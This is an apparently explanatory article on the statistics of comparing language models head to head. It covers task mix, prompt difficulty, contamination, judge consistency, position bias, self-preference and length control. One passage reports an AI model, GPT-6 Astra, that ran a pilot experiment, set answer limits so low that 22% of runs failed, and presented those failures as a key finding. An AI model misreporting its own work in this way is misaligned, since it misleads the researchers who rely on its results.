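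Some benchmark designers choose their mix of fields deliberately. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticised tests that select fields by their share of the economy, because AI has far more effect in some fields than in others. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in the 11 fields they consider most valuable for frontier models, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and leaves out government and real estate. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. The overall ranking might be useful to an investor in AI, but a town council would need one based on a different mix of fields.

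The 206 tasks average fewer than 19 per field. If each of 19 tasks gave one untied verdict between two models, the test would reliably detect a difference only if the better model's true win rate were about 83% or higher. A test with so few tasks per field can show that a model is very weak in one field, but it cannot rank close rivals field by field.

### Easy prompts and hard prompts

Two models of very different ability may both answer "What is the capital of France?" perfectly. Suppose that 80% of a tester's prompts are this easy, and that judges who see no difference pick an answer at random. On the other 20%, the better model wins 70% of the time. Its overall win rate is then

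0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 70% = 54%

If a fifth of the prompts are hard, and a model wins 70% of the votes on those and 50% on the easy ones, its overall win rate is 54%. Detecting that 54% with 80% power takes about 1,225 votes, whereas detecting the 70% on hard prompts alone takes 49. Letting judges declare ties means a mixed set needs far fewer comparisons. If they call every easy prompt a tie and the tester drops the ties, it takes about 245 comparisons to collect the 49 useful votes.

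Prompts that are too hard have the same effect, since judges may see little difference between two useless answers. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to check the range of difficulty and to watch for tests on which the strongest models all score too high to be distinguished.

Epoch's tests of models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game with adjustable difficulty, show that a test can be too easy or too hard to rank some models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At the base setting, the best models won over 90% of their runs, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%, so no rival could have beaten it by more than two percentage points. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. The hardest setting separates those two from the rest, but ranking the rest would require a level in between.

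Removing the easy prompts in the example above would raise the better model's win rate from 54% to 70%, but the 70% would apply only to hard prompts. If 80% of the prompts users send are easy, 54% is the right figure for them, and many of them could use the cheaper model without noticing a difference. Lee recommends open-ended prompts when the aim is realism or broad coverage, and curated ones when the aim is to rank models on a small budget. Lee does not regard larger margins on a curated set as artificially inflated, because such a set concentrates on tasks where models differ more consistently. This reasoning holds as long as the tester makes clear that the result is about those tasks. However, curation does not guarantee a clearer result, since MT-Bench, the curated set in Lee's data, did not have the larger median margin.

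The way a tester finds hard prompts can also bias the comparison. If the tester collects requests that model B has answered badly and then compares B with A on them, B is at a disadvantage, even if A fails just as often on other requests. Removing tasks that a model passes creates a similar bias. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) removed a basic chart-making task from a set of Epoch's own work tasks because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. This was sensible, since Epoch has partly automated that step and wanted to measure what remains. But the omission lowers Fable's average relative to any model that would have failed the task. It also lowers scores overall. For example, a model that averages 65% on 11 tasks would average 68% if a twelfth task, on which it scores 100%, were added.

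Testers can avoid this bias by rating difficulty without using the models under comparison. They can ask people who do the work how hard each request is, or judge it from older models' answers. They can then draw prompts from each level of difficulty, as they would from any other category.

### Fixing the set before the answers arrive

Every collection of prompts contains some that should be removed, such as duplicates, garbled text and questions that refer to a missing attachment. A tester who chooses which to remove after reading the answers can unintentionally change the winner. If A wins 510 of 1,000 untied votes, removing 21 of A's wins puts B ahead. When a model wins a share 0.5 + δ of n untied votes, removing more than 2δn of its wins reverses the result.

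A statistically significant result offers less protection than one might expect. To be just significant at the 5% level, a lead needs to be about 1.96√n wins, and that number grows more slowly than the number of votes:

| Untied votes | Lead needed for significance | Share of votes whose removal cancels the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 62 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 196 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,960 | 0.2% |

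The last column assumes the worst case, that all the removed votes went to the leader. Random removals would hardly change the win rate, but removals are seldom random when the person making them knows the verdicts. In a very large test, a bias affecting one vote in five hundred is enough to change the result. Leaderboards that rank many models with small gaps between them have the same weakness. OpenAssistant's near-even result against GPT-3.5-turbo depended on a few outlier prompts, so the problem can arise in practice.

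The tester should write down the rules for excluding prompts, apply them, and store a dated copy of the final set before either model answers. If a faulty prompt turns up later, someone who has not seen the verdicts can decide whether it breaks a rule. Reporting the win rate with and without the removed prompts lets readers see whether removing them changed the result.

Prompts also need precise wording. A request to "summarise this contract" leaves the length and the reader open, and one model's choices may match what the tester wants better than the other's. Asking instead to "summarise this contract for a tenant in five sentences" may remove that advantage. A single instruction can matter a great deal. In AlpacaFarm, ChatGPT gained 33 points after the team dropped one instruction about length.

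Testers should keep the users' wording in real requests, including spelling mistakes. When testers write the requests themselves, it is safer to use several phrasings of each task than one. As in Kaplan's study, however, all phrasings of one task count as a single prompt.

Some developers want to give each model the instructions that suit it best. The International Network allows this when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a badly suited prompt reveals little about that. It asks evaluators to judge all the outputs by the same criteria and to record every revision of the prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A comparison also requires equal effort on each model's prompt, because a developer who spends a week improving the instructions for its own model and an hour on the rival's is partly measuring the difference in effort.

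Limits on answer length can mislead in the same way. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A human tester could easily make the same mistake, and trying a few prompts first would usually reveal it.

### Prompts the models have already seen

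Contamination occurs when a model has trained on the test prompts or on good answers to them. The model may then do better in the test than in use. If both models benefit equally, the win rate may change little. But suppose model A trained on 100 of a test's 500 prompts and model B trained on none of them. If A wins 80% of those 100 and each model wins half of the other 400, A's win rate will be 56%, and readers won't be able to identify the cause from the overall count.

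The International Network notes that keeping the questions or the answers private reduces the risk, but warns that training on a test's format can raise scores even if the exact questions are new. Outsiders cannot inspect private prompts, but a tester can publish the selection method and a random sample of the prompts, retire that sample, and keep the rest for later tests.

Testing models on new material can partly check whether their scores depend on prior knowledge. Slay the Spire came out nearly a decade ago, and models know a great deal about it, so Epoch's researchers also tested them on a sequel released in 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting, twice its rate in the original. But that setting is easier than the original's, since top human players win an estimated 95% of runs on it, compared with 85% in the original. Mantell and Stewart inferred only that prior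 knowledge was not the sole source of the earlier scores. How much it contributed is unknown, because the games differ in difficulty as well as age.

In a head-to-head comparison, both models answer the new prompts, so a general change in difficulty matters less. The tester can compare A's win rate on old public prompts with its win rate on prompts written after both models finished training. In the example above, A would win 80% of the contaminated prompts but only about half of the new ones, a drop large enough to justify discarding the old prompts. A small drop is harder to interpret because the new prompts may cover different topics.

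### A tie on an index and a gap at work

Epoch's results in November 2026 showed how much the verdict on two leading models can depend on the tasks. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The work was graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the full standard on any task.

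Epoch ran an earlier round of the same exercise in October, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had one attempt per task, without human help, and was scored on the share of requirements it met in a rubric. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessors of the November pair, tied at about 65%. Hong and colleagues do not give the number of graders in their summary, so readers cannot tell how much one person's taste affected the scores.

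If the November round also had 11 tasks, its precision depends on how much the gap between the two models varied from task to task. Let s be the standard deviation of those gaps. The standard error of the average gap is s/√11, and with so few tasks a 95% interval extends 2.23 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The 17-point lead is then significant only if

s < 17 × √11/2.23 ≈ 25 points

Rubric items are not independent evidence, because one bad decision early in a task can make a model fail many of them. Tasks within one area may also resemble one another. If the five areas are the real sample, the standard deviation of the gaps between areas must be below about 14 points. Readers need the scores for each task to check how similar the tasks are or calculate that standard deviation.

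The October tie is no more certain. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 25 points, a 95% interval around a tie would extend 17 points each way, so the predecessors could have been as far apart as the November models appeared to be. Every model failed every task, but some may still be able to meet the full standard occasionally. A model that could do so on 24% of such tasks would fail all 11 about one time in twenty.

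Such a small test shows only that Fable 5.2 did better on these tasks, with these graders and one attempt each. That is still a good reason for an organisation with similar work to run its own test before relying on a tie in a general index. The result does not establish that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general, and Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The choice of tasks probably explains part of that disagreement, but the two tests may also have differed in grading and in the tools the models could use.

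A plausible reason the index and Epoch's work differ is that benchmarks contain more clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than open-ended ones that require judgment, because defined tasks are easier to grade. Hong and colleagues found in October that models did better on the defined tasks. Two models could therefore tie on most benchmarks and differ in judgment, though 11 tasks are too few to confirm that this separates Fable 5.2 from Astra.

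### If no set is representative

No set of prompts represents everything people ask of language models. Uses change from month to month, and even Arena's millions of votes come from people who chose to visit the site. If a valid test required a representative sample of all use, nobody could run one.

A sample only has to represent the population named in the claim. "Model A is better" names no definite population. A claim that others can check is "our judges preferred A's answers on 500 requests drawn at random from last year's customer emails." In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho tested models on three tasks from his own work and acknowledged that they did not fully represent his job. His results are still informative about those three tasks, one of which was transferring a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website.

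If the tester publishes the win rate and number of votes for each category, readers can recalculate the result for their own mix of requests. In the earlier example, an office where letters make up 60% of requests would get a win rate for model A of 0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 42% = 52.8%. If A wins in every category, it leads for any mix of those categories. If each model wins some, the tester can report the mix at which they tie, such as 44% letters in the example, and readers need only know whether their own share is higher or lower.

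Reweighting results by category works only as well as the categories do. A model that writes good letters of complaint may write poor letters of condolence, and a single figure for "letters" would then mislead a reader who needs condolences. Finer categories reduce that problem but leave fewer votes in each, so a tester with a few hundred prompts can usually use only three or four. The tester should base them on the differences that matter most to the intended users. Reweighting cannot help with tasks that the sample did not include, such as letters in Welsh in a test conducted in English, so the tester should list those gaps next to the result.

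## Choosing and checking the judges

Good prompts are of little use if the judges cannot tell which answer is better. A judge may contradict itself, preferring A's letter today and B's tomorrow. Two judges may each be consistent but disagree, because one values brevity and the other detail. Or all the judges may share a bias, for instance if none of them can spot a wrong dose in a medical answer. Extra votes help with some of these problems and not with others:

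| Problem | Repeating the same judge | Adding judges of the same kind | Adding a different kind of judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge contradicts itself | Averages out the error | Averages out the error | Averages out the error |
| Judges disagree with one another | No help | Averages out individual tastes | Averages out individual tastes |
| Judges share a bias | No help | No help | Can reveal the bias, if the new judges do not share it |

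### How judging errors hide a gap

Suppose that model A gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, so that a judge who never erred would give it a true win rate of 60%. A real judge picks the better answer with probability a, whichever model wrote it. Model A then wins when its answer is better and the judge notices, and also when its answer is worse and the judge errs:

win rate = 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a)

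At a = 0.7 this is 0.42 + 0.12, or 54%. In general, judging errors shrink a margin δ to (2a − 1)δ and multiply the votes needed to detect it by 1/(2a − 1)².

| Probability a of picking the better answer | Win rate, if A is better on 60% of prompts | Untied votes for 80% power | Share of prompts on which A is better, if its win rate is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 196 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 306 | 56% |
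| 0.8 | 56% | 544 | 58% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 1,225 | 62.5% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 4,900 | 75% |

The last column matters most for parity claims. With judges who are right 70% of the time, a tester who collects enough votes could conclude that two models are equivalent within 5 points even though one gives the better answer on 62% of prompts. To rule out a real gap of more than 5 points, the tester would have to show that the win rate under these judges lies within 2 points of 50%. If the models are equal, that takes about 5,350 votes instead of 857.

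The formula assumes that one answer is better and that the judge is equally accurate on every prompt. In matters of taste there may be no better answer, and a claim about what users prefer needs no correction if the judges resemble those users. Errors also do less harm if they fall mostly on pairs of answers that barely differ. But if the judge errs more often when A's answer is better than when B's is, the resulting bias can move the win rate past 50% and reverse the ranking.

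### How consistent judges are

In 2023, *AlpacaEval* collected four human verdicts on each of about 650 pairs of answers. One person agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. If all four were equally accurate and erred independently, that corresponds to an a of about 0.74, so the 70% in the example is realistic for crowdworkers. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time. Neither agreement rate is impressive, since a rule that always picked the longer answer reached 62.2%.

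GPT-4 agreed with the majority more often than a person did because its verdicts were more consistent, not because they matched people's preferences better. The same table separates each judge's inconsistency from its disagreement with the usual human verdict. A single human verdict differed from the usual human verdict 34.3% of the time, and a single GPT-4 verdict differed from GPT-4's usual verdict 14.6% of the time. But GPT-4's usual verdict differed from the usual human one on 28.4% of pairs. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team had only four verdicts per pair to determine the usual one. Collecting more verdicts per pair would reduce the human error but leave most of GPT-4's disagreement with people in place.

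Newer model judges are even more consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 17 models judge the same pairs three to five times at temperature 0. Verdicts matched the judge's own majority verdict on the same pair 96.9% of the time on MT-Bench and 95.0% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose items have objectively correct answers. The researchers switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the figures may differ for models used normally.

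Judges are less consistent on close pairs and at higher temperatures. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 pairs of similar quality and had two OpenAI models judge each pair 50 times at the default temperature. The reversal rate averaged 13.6%, the figure Kaplan cites, but varied widely among pairs. For half of the pairs it was at most 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while for eight pairs per judge it exceeded 20%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so position rather than chance may explain some of these reversals. At temperature 0, the judges' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

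A single verdict matched the majority of 50 repeated verdicts about 87% of the time. Raising this to 95% took 11 repetitions, and on the least stable pairs even 50 were not enough. More repetition would not resolve the disagreement between the two judges, whose majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 pairs, or the effect of rewording the instructions, which changed the majority in 5 of 20 cases.

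People are less consistent than model judges. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, though with so few cases that difference could be chance. One person's verdict on a close pair may therefore be only a little more informative than a random choice.

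Repeated judgments, like other repeated votes, are worth collecting only when prompts are expensive. If each verdict is right 70% of the time (a = 0.7) and errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is right 78% of the time. Detecting the 60–40 gap then takes about 610 prompts instead of 1,225, but the number of verdicts needed rises from 1,225 to more than 1,800.

### Position bias

Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on the 80 questions that LMSYS had used for its "90%" claim. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 66 of the 80 when its answer came second and 2 when it came first, although the judge was instructed not to let the order affect its verdict. GPT-4 favoured the first answer, but less strongly. Vicuna won 41 when its answer came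 first and 19 when it came second, and GPT-4's verdict changed with the order on 37 questions.

Balancing or shuffling the order cancels this advantage, but verdicts that depend on position still pull the result towards 50%. Averaged over both orders, ChatGPT's verdicts give Vicuna a win rate of 42.5%, but on 66 of the 80 questions the verdict depended on the order and carried almost no information about quality. Vicuna won at most two of the other 14. Fourteen questions are too few to establish which model is better, particularly when one of them is the judge, but a near-even result from a judge so easily swayed by order is not evidence that the models are equally good.

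Newer judges vary widely in how often their verdicts change when the answers are swapped. Three groups besides Norman and colleagues measured this. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used chatbot answers containing advertising, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) used long texts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used summaries of 200 newspaper articles, all cut to about the same relative length.

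| Study | Judges | Material | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 17 models | MT-Bench | 3.5% to 18.9%, average 9.9% |
| Norman and colleagues | The same 17 | JudgeBench | 2.0% to 38.0%, average 17.3% |
| *LLMAdBench* | Eight models | Answers with advertising | 24.4% at best, average 31.4% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four models | News summaries, no ties allowed | 24% to 53% |
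| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge* | GPT-5.2 | One set of long texts | 55.6% |
| *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge* | GPT-4o-mini | Another set of long texts | 78.7% |

The studies treat ties differently, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences show that a judge's consistency on one kind of material does not reliably predict its consistency on another. GPT-4o-mini changed 12.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, 38.0% on JudgeBench and 78.7% on long texts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 2% on JudgeBench, which suggests that strong judges can be almost fully consistent when one answer is clearly correct.

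A judge can also give highly consistent verdicts and still be badly biased by the order of the answers. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen 3 8B repeated its majority verdict 99.5% of the time on MT-Bench, more than any other judge, but changed 18.9% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. A tester who repeated the judgments without swapping the answers would have rated it the most reliable judge.

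The order in which a judge sees two answers matters most when they are close in quality. With GPT-4 as judge, Wang and colleagues found that swapping the order changed the verdict on 46% of questions for Vicuna against ChatGPT, but on only 5% for Vicuna against the much weaker Alpaca. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found the same pattern with texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they are for students to understand. Claims of parity come from comparing models of similar quality, where position bias is worst.

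The direction of a judge's position bias is hard to predict. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries for 908 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose the second summary both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for only 142 pairs, and its preference for one position was much weaker. Zarei and colleagues found that the prompt's layout could reverse the direction of the bias. Their judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the pair and the second if it came after. A tester therefore cannot measure a judge's bias once and subtract it from every later test.

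Zarei and colleagues let judges call two summaries equal and had them assess each criterion separately before giving a verdict. Together, these changes reduced the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the summaries by 44% to 65%. The judges became more consistent, but the team had no human verdicts to compare with, so it couldn't tell whether they also became more accurate.

### Self-preference

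A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or it may have written the best answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by having different judges rank the same answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked during their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26).

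In a ranking of eight, moving up one place means beating one more of seven rivals, so the published ranks can be converted into win rates:

| Model | Win rate against the other seven, judged by itself | Win rate against the other seven, judged by the others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 50% |
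| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19% | 14% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was average when other models judged it, but it won nine in ten of its comparisons when it was the judge. Using both Sol and Claude Opus 5 as judges would not cancel this bias in a comparison between them, because Sol gained 42 points from judging itself and Opus gained 14.

Hiding the names did not reduce the bias. On a subset of 200 questions, it averaged 1.24 places without names and 1.15 with them. The judges probably respond to style or habits of reasoning that resemble their own, rather than to the developer's name. Using another model from the same developer as the judge may not remove the bias either. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, though this average includes each judge's own answer.

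Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, so the study does not show whether doctors would agree with a model or with its rivals. The bias was only about half as large in 200 simulated consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged their summaries. Self-preference therefore varies with the judge and the task, but it can reach 42 points, which is a good reason to keep both contestants, and other models from their developers, off the panel.

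### Errors that judges share

A panel of models from several developers dilutes self-preference, but it contains less independent opinion than its size suggests. By the design-effect formula for clustered questions, k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time, not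 nearly always.

Stronger judges may share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the accepted answer in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to form a panel of eleven raised that figure to 3.8, but the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. Testers should therefore put the accuracy of judges ahead of their variety.

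High agreement among models is weak evidence of accuracy. In *TaP* (2025), models agreed with one another on more than 90% of preferences, while people agreed on nearly 80%. The models may have agreed more often because they were more accurate or because they shared habits that people lack.

Counting each judge's vote as independent overstates the evidence, as it does with any repeated votes on the same prompts. Hossain and colleagues simulated many tests from their data, each with 100 pairs and ten judges. In up to 28% of the tests, the difference was significant when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent but not when they counted each pair once.

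### What crowdworkers, experts and models detect

Crowdworkers can report which answer ordinary readers like, but they often miss differences that need knowledge or close reading, as the Berkeley study of imitation models showed for factual errors. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) examined SummEval, a set of summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings depended mainly on which article was being summarized. A comparison judged by such crowdworkers would tend to show the systems as equal, whatever their quality. One model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and only 0.04 with the crowdworkers', so a claim that a judge agrees with humans means little unless the tester specifies which humans.

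Crowdworkers may also blur distinct qualities together. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that their ratings did not separate coherence, factual consistency, relevance and fluency. Two model judges came much closer to the experts than the crowdworkers did on the first three, but on fluency both the models and the crowdworkers disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that experts had rated dismissive. That figure overstates how often any single crowdworker missed the dismissal, because a conversation counted even if only one of them did.

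An earlier paper, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), seems to show the opposite. It tested 11 models on 20 sets of human judgments and found that the models' ratings agreed more with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. But the experts and non-experts had mostly rated different material, so the tasks themselves may explain the difference. The SummEval comparison avoids this problem because both groups rated the same summaries, though it covers only one task.

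Models judge best when there is a right answer. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues measured agreement with the correct verdict by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.31. On MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference, all 21 judges in the study scored between 0.38 and 0.51. The older models that Bavaresco and colleagues tested were weak at judging safety. The models' agreement with people was near zero on medical safety and below zero on the safety of conversations, partly because the researchers substituted random verdicts when models refused to answer.

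Experts disagree too, especially on broad questions. In *PRBench* (2025), two professionals who checked answers against a list of specific criteria reached a kappa of 0.59, and the best model judges agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts choosing the better of two research reports agreed only 58% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.16 if both choices are equally common. The two studies used different material, but experts will probably agree more often on a specific question, such as "Is the dose correct?", than on "Which answer is better?"

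| Judge | Suited to | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | What ordinary readers prefer | Factual errors, and differences that need training or close reading |
| Experts | Errors in their own field, when asked about specific points | What lay readers want; they are also too expensive for most large tests |
| Language models | Thousands of pairs, and answers that are clearly right or wrong | Errors that the models share, and faults in answers that resemble their own |

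### A procedure for checking judges

A tester can combine the three kinds of judge so that the cheap ones supply the numbers and the expensive ones check them.

1. Run a pilot of about 50 pairs from the same source as the main test. Include a few pairs in which both answers are identical, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did to check its human raters, and a few in which one answer contains a planted error. A judge who prefers one of two identical answers or overlooks the errors needs better instructions or a replacement.
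2. Show every pair to each model judge in both orders. Count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie, and report how often this happens. People remember what they have read, so give them a random order and repeat only a small share of the pairs, reversed and after a delay.
3. Have each judge repeat a sample of its verdicts at least three times. If nearly all of them match, spend the remaining money on new prompts. If many change, decide from the pilot how many repetitions to buy.
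4. Use accurate judges from several developers, but none from the developers of the models under comparison. Publish each judge's win rate as well as the combined one. If one judge puts A at 56% and another puts it at 47%, readers should know that the winner depends on the judge.
5. Draw a random subset of the pairs for experts, who should see neither the models' names nor the other judges' verdicts. Checking only the pairs on which the model judges disagree would miss the errors they share. At least two experts should see each pair, because without their agreement with each other the tester cannot interpret their agreement with the model.
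6. Report all agreement with its interval, and say how it treats ties.

How ties are handled can change an agreement figure more than the choice of judge does. Norman and colleagues report agreement of about 85% for good judges on MT-Bench but a kappa of only about 0.5. Most of the gap probably arises because they excluded pairs that people had called ties from the percentage but not from kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but correcting 85% for chance would give 0.78 if the three verdicts were equally common.

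Small expert checks leave a lot of room for error. In *The Alien Space of Science*, a model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other. But the check covered only 10 pairs of reports, with five experts on each, and the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may track expert opinion very well or hardly at all. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gave a more precise estimate because 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers. Its model judge's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.62. A typical crowdworker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32.

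Low agreement among the human judges can also make a useless model judge look acceptable. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test for whether a model may replace human judges, and the test allows the model more leeway when the humans disagree more. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. The paper recommends using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

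In a head-to-head comparison, the direction of the disagreements between a model judge and experts matters more than their number. Suppose experts check 100 pairs and disagree with the judge on 20. If the judge favoured A in ten of those and B in the other ten, the errors cancel and A's win rate matches the experts' figure. If it favoured A in all 20, it has raised A's win rate by 20 points. With 20% disagreement, checking 100 pairs measures this shift to within about 9 points, and checking 400 measures it to within about 4. A developer who wants to use a model judge to claim parity within 5 points therefore needs several hundred expert checks.

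## Separating style from substance

Judges may prefer the same styles even when a panel includes both people and language models. A style confound is a difference in length, formatting or tone that changes the judge's choice without changing the quality being compared. It can give a model a false lead, or hide a real lead by making the win counts nearly even.

### How style changes a verdict

Length has the best-documented effect. In *AlpacaEval*, when two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, ChatGPT picked the longer one 59% of the time and Llama 3 70B 79%, compared with 64% for crowdworkers. GPT-4's rate ranged from 60% to 74%, depending on its instructions. These rates alone do not prove a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. Always picking the longer answer agreed with the human majority almost as often as a single person did, but the ranking of nine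 models it produced had a correlation of only 0.27 with the ranking from human votes. Nine models are too few for a reliable correlation, but length seems to predict single verdicts better than it predicts which model people prefer overall.

Lists, headings and bold type make an answer easier to scan and can make it look better organised than it is. A confident tone matters most when the judge cannot check the content, as with the imitation models that copied ChatGPT's authoritative manner and its lists. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Warmth and emoji may also win votes. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, noted that newer models on Arena wrote more expressively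 than older ones and tested whether this raised their rankings.

Hiding the models' names removes the influence of reputation, but the judge still sees each model's style. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, models had an advantage in these votes if they came from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat. Users may have preferred a familiar style, or those models may have continued the conversation better.

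An experiment can separate style from content by changing only the style. Remeli and Hardt (2026) did this in *Correct Looks Better*, an ICML paper, by adding the kind of repetition that models produce when they fail to stop after their final answer. They took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning problems and appended three copies of the question and answer to one answer in each pair. The judge, OpenAI's o3, chose answer A 65% of the time when neither answer had the added text, 29% when A had it and 81% when B had it. The repetition added no information, so the 52-point difference between the last two figures came from presentation.

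On pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the swing fell to 7 points, with a 95% interval from 21 points against the repetitive answer to 6 points in its favour. The judge apparently relied on correctness where it could, though the interval is also consistent with a moderate effect of style. In Remeli and Hardt's main comparisons, both answers were correct or both were incorrect in about 58% of pairs. This share is likely to be high for two models of similar ability, so style has the most influence in the comparisons that lead to parity claims.

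### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This is a counterfactual question, since the judge never saw such answers. They estimated the result with a regression, a formula fitted to the judge's actual preferences. For model m, its opponent b and prompt x, the formula is

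P(judge prefers m) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(L/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

- θ_m − θ_b is m's general advantage over b.
- L is the number of characters by which m's answer is longer, and s is the standard deviation of L across prompts. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The function tanh makes the effect level off: it equals 0.76 when L is one standard deviation and 0.96 when L is two.
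- γ_x measures how difficult prompt x is for b, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty changes m's chances.

The calculation has three steps.

1. Collect the judge's preferences on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts.
2. Estimate γ_x from all the models on the leaderboard, then fit the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves the old scores unchanged.
3. Set L to zero on every prompt, recalculate the probabilities and average them. The result is the length-controlled win rate.

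Dubois and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, the standard opponent in AlpacaEval 2.0. They told it to answer with as much detail as possible and compared these answers with its normal ones. The detailed answers had a raw win rate of 64.3%. With 805 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 68%, and sampling error can't explain the lead. Controlling for length reduced the win rate to 51.6%.

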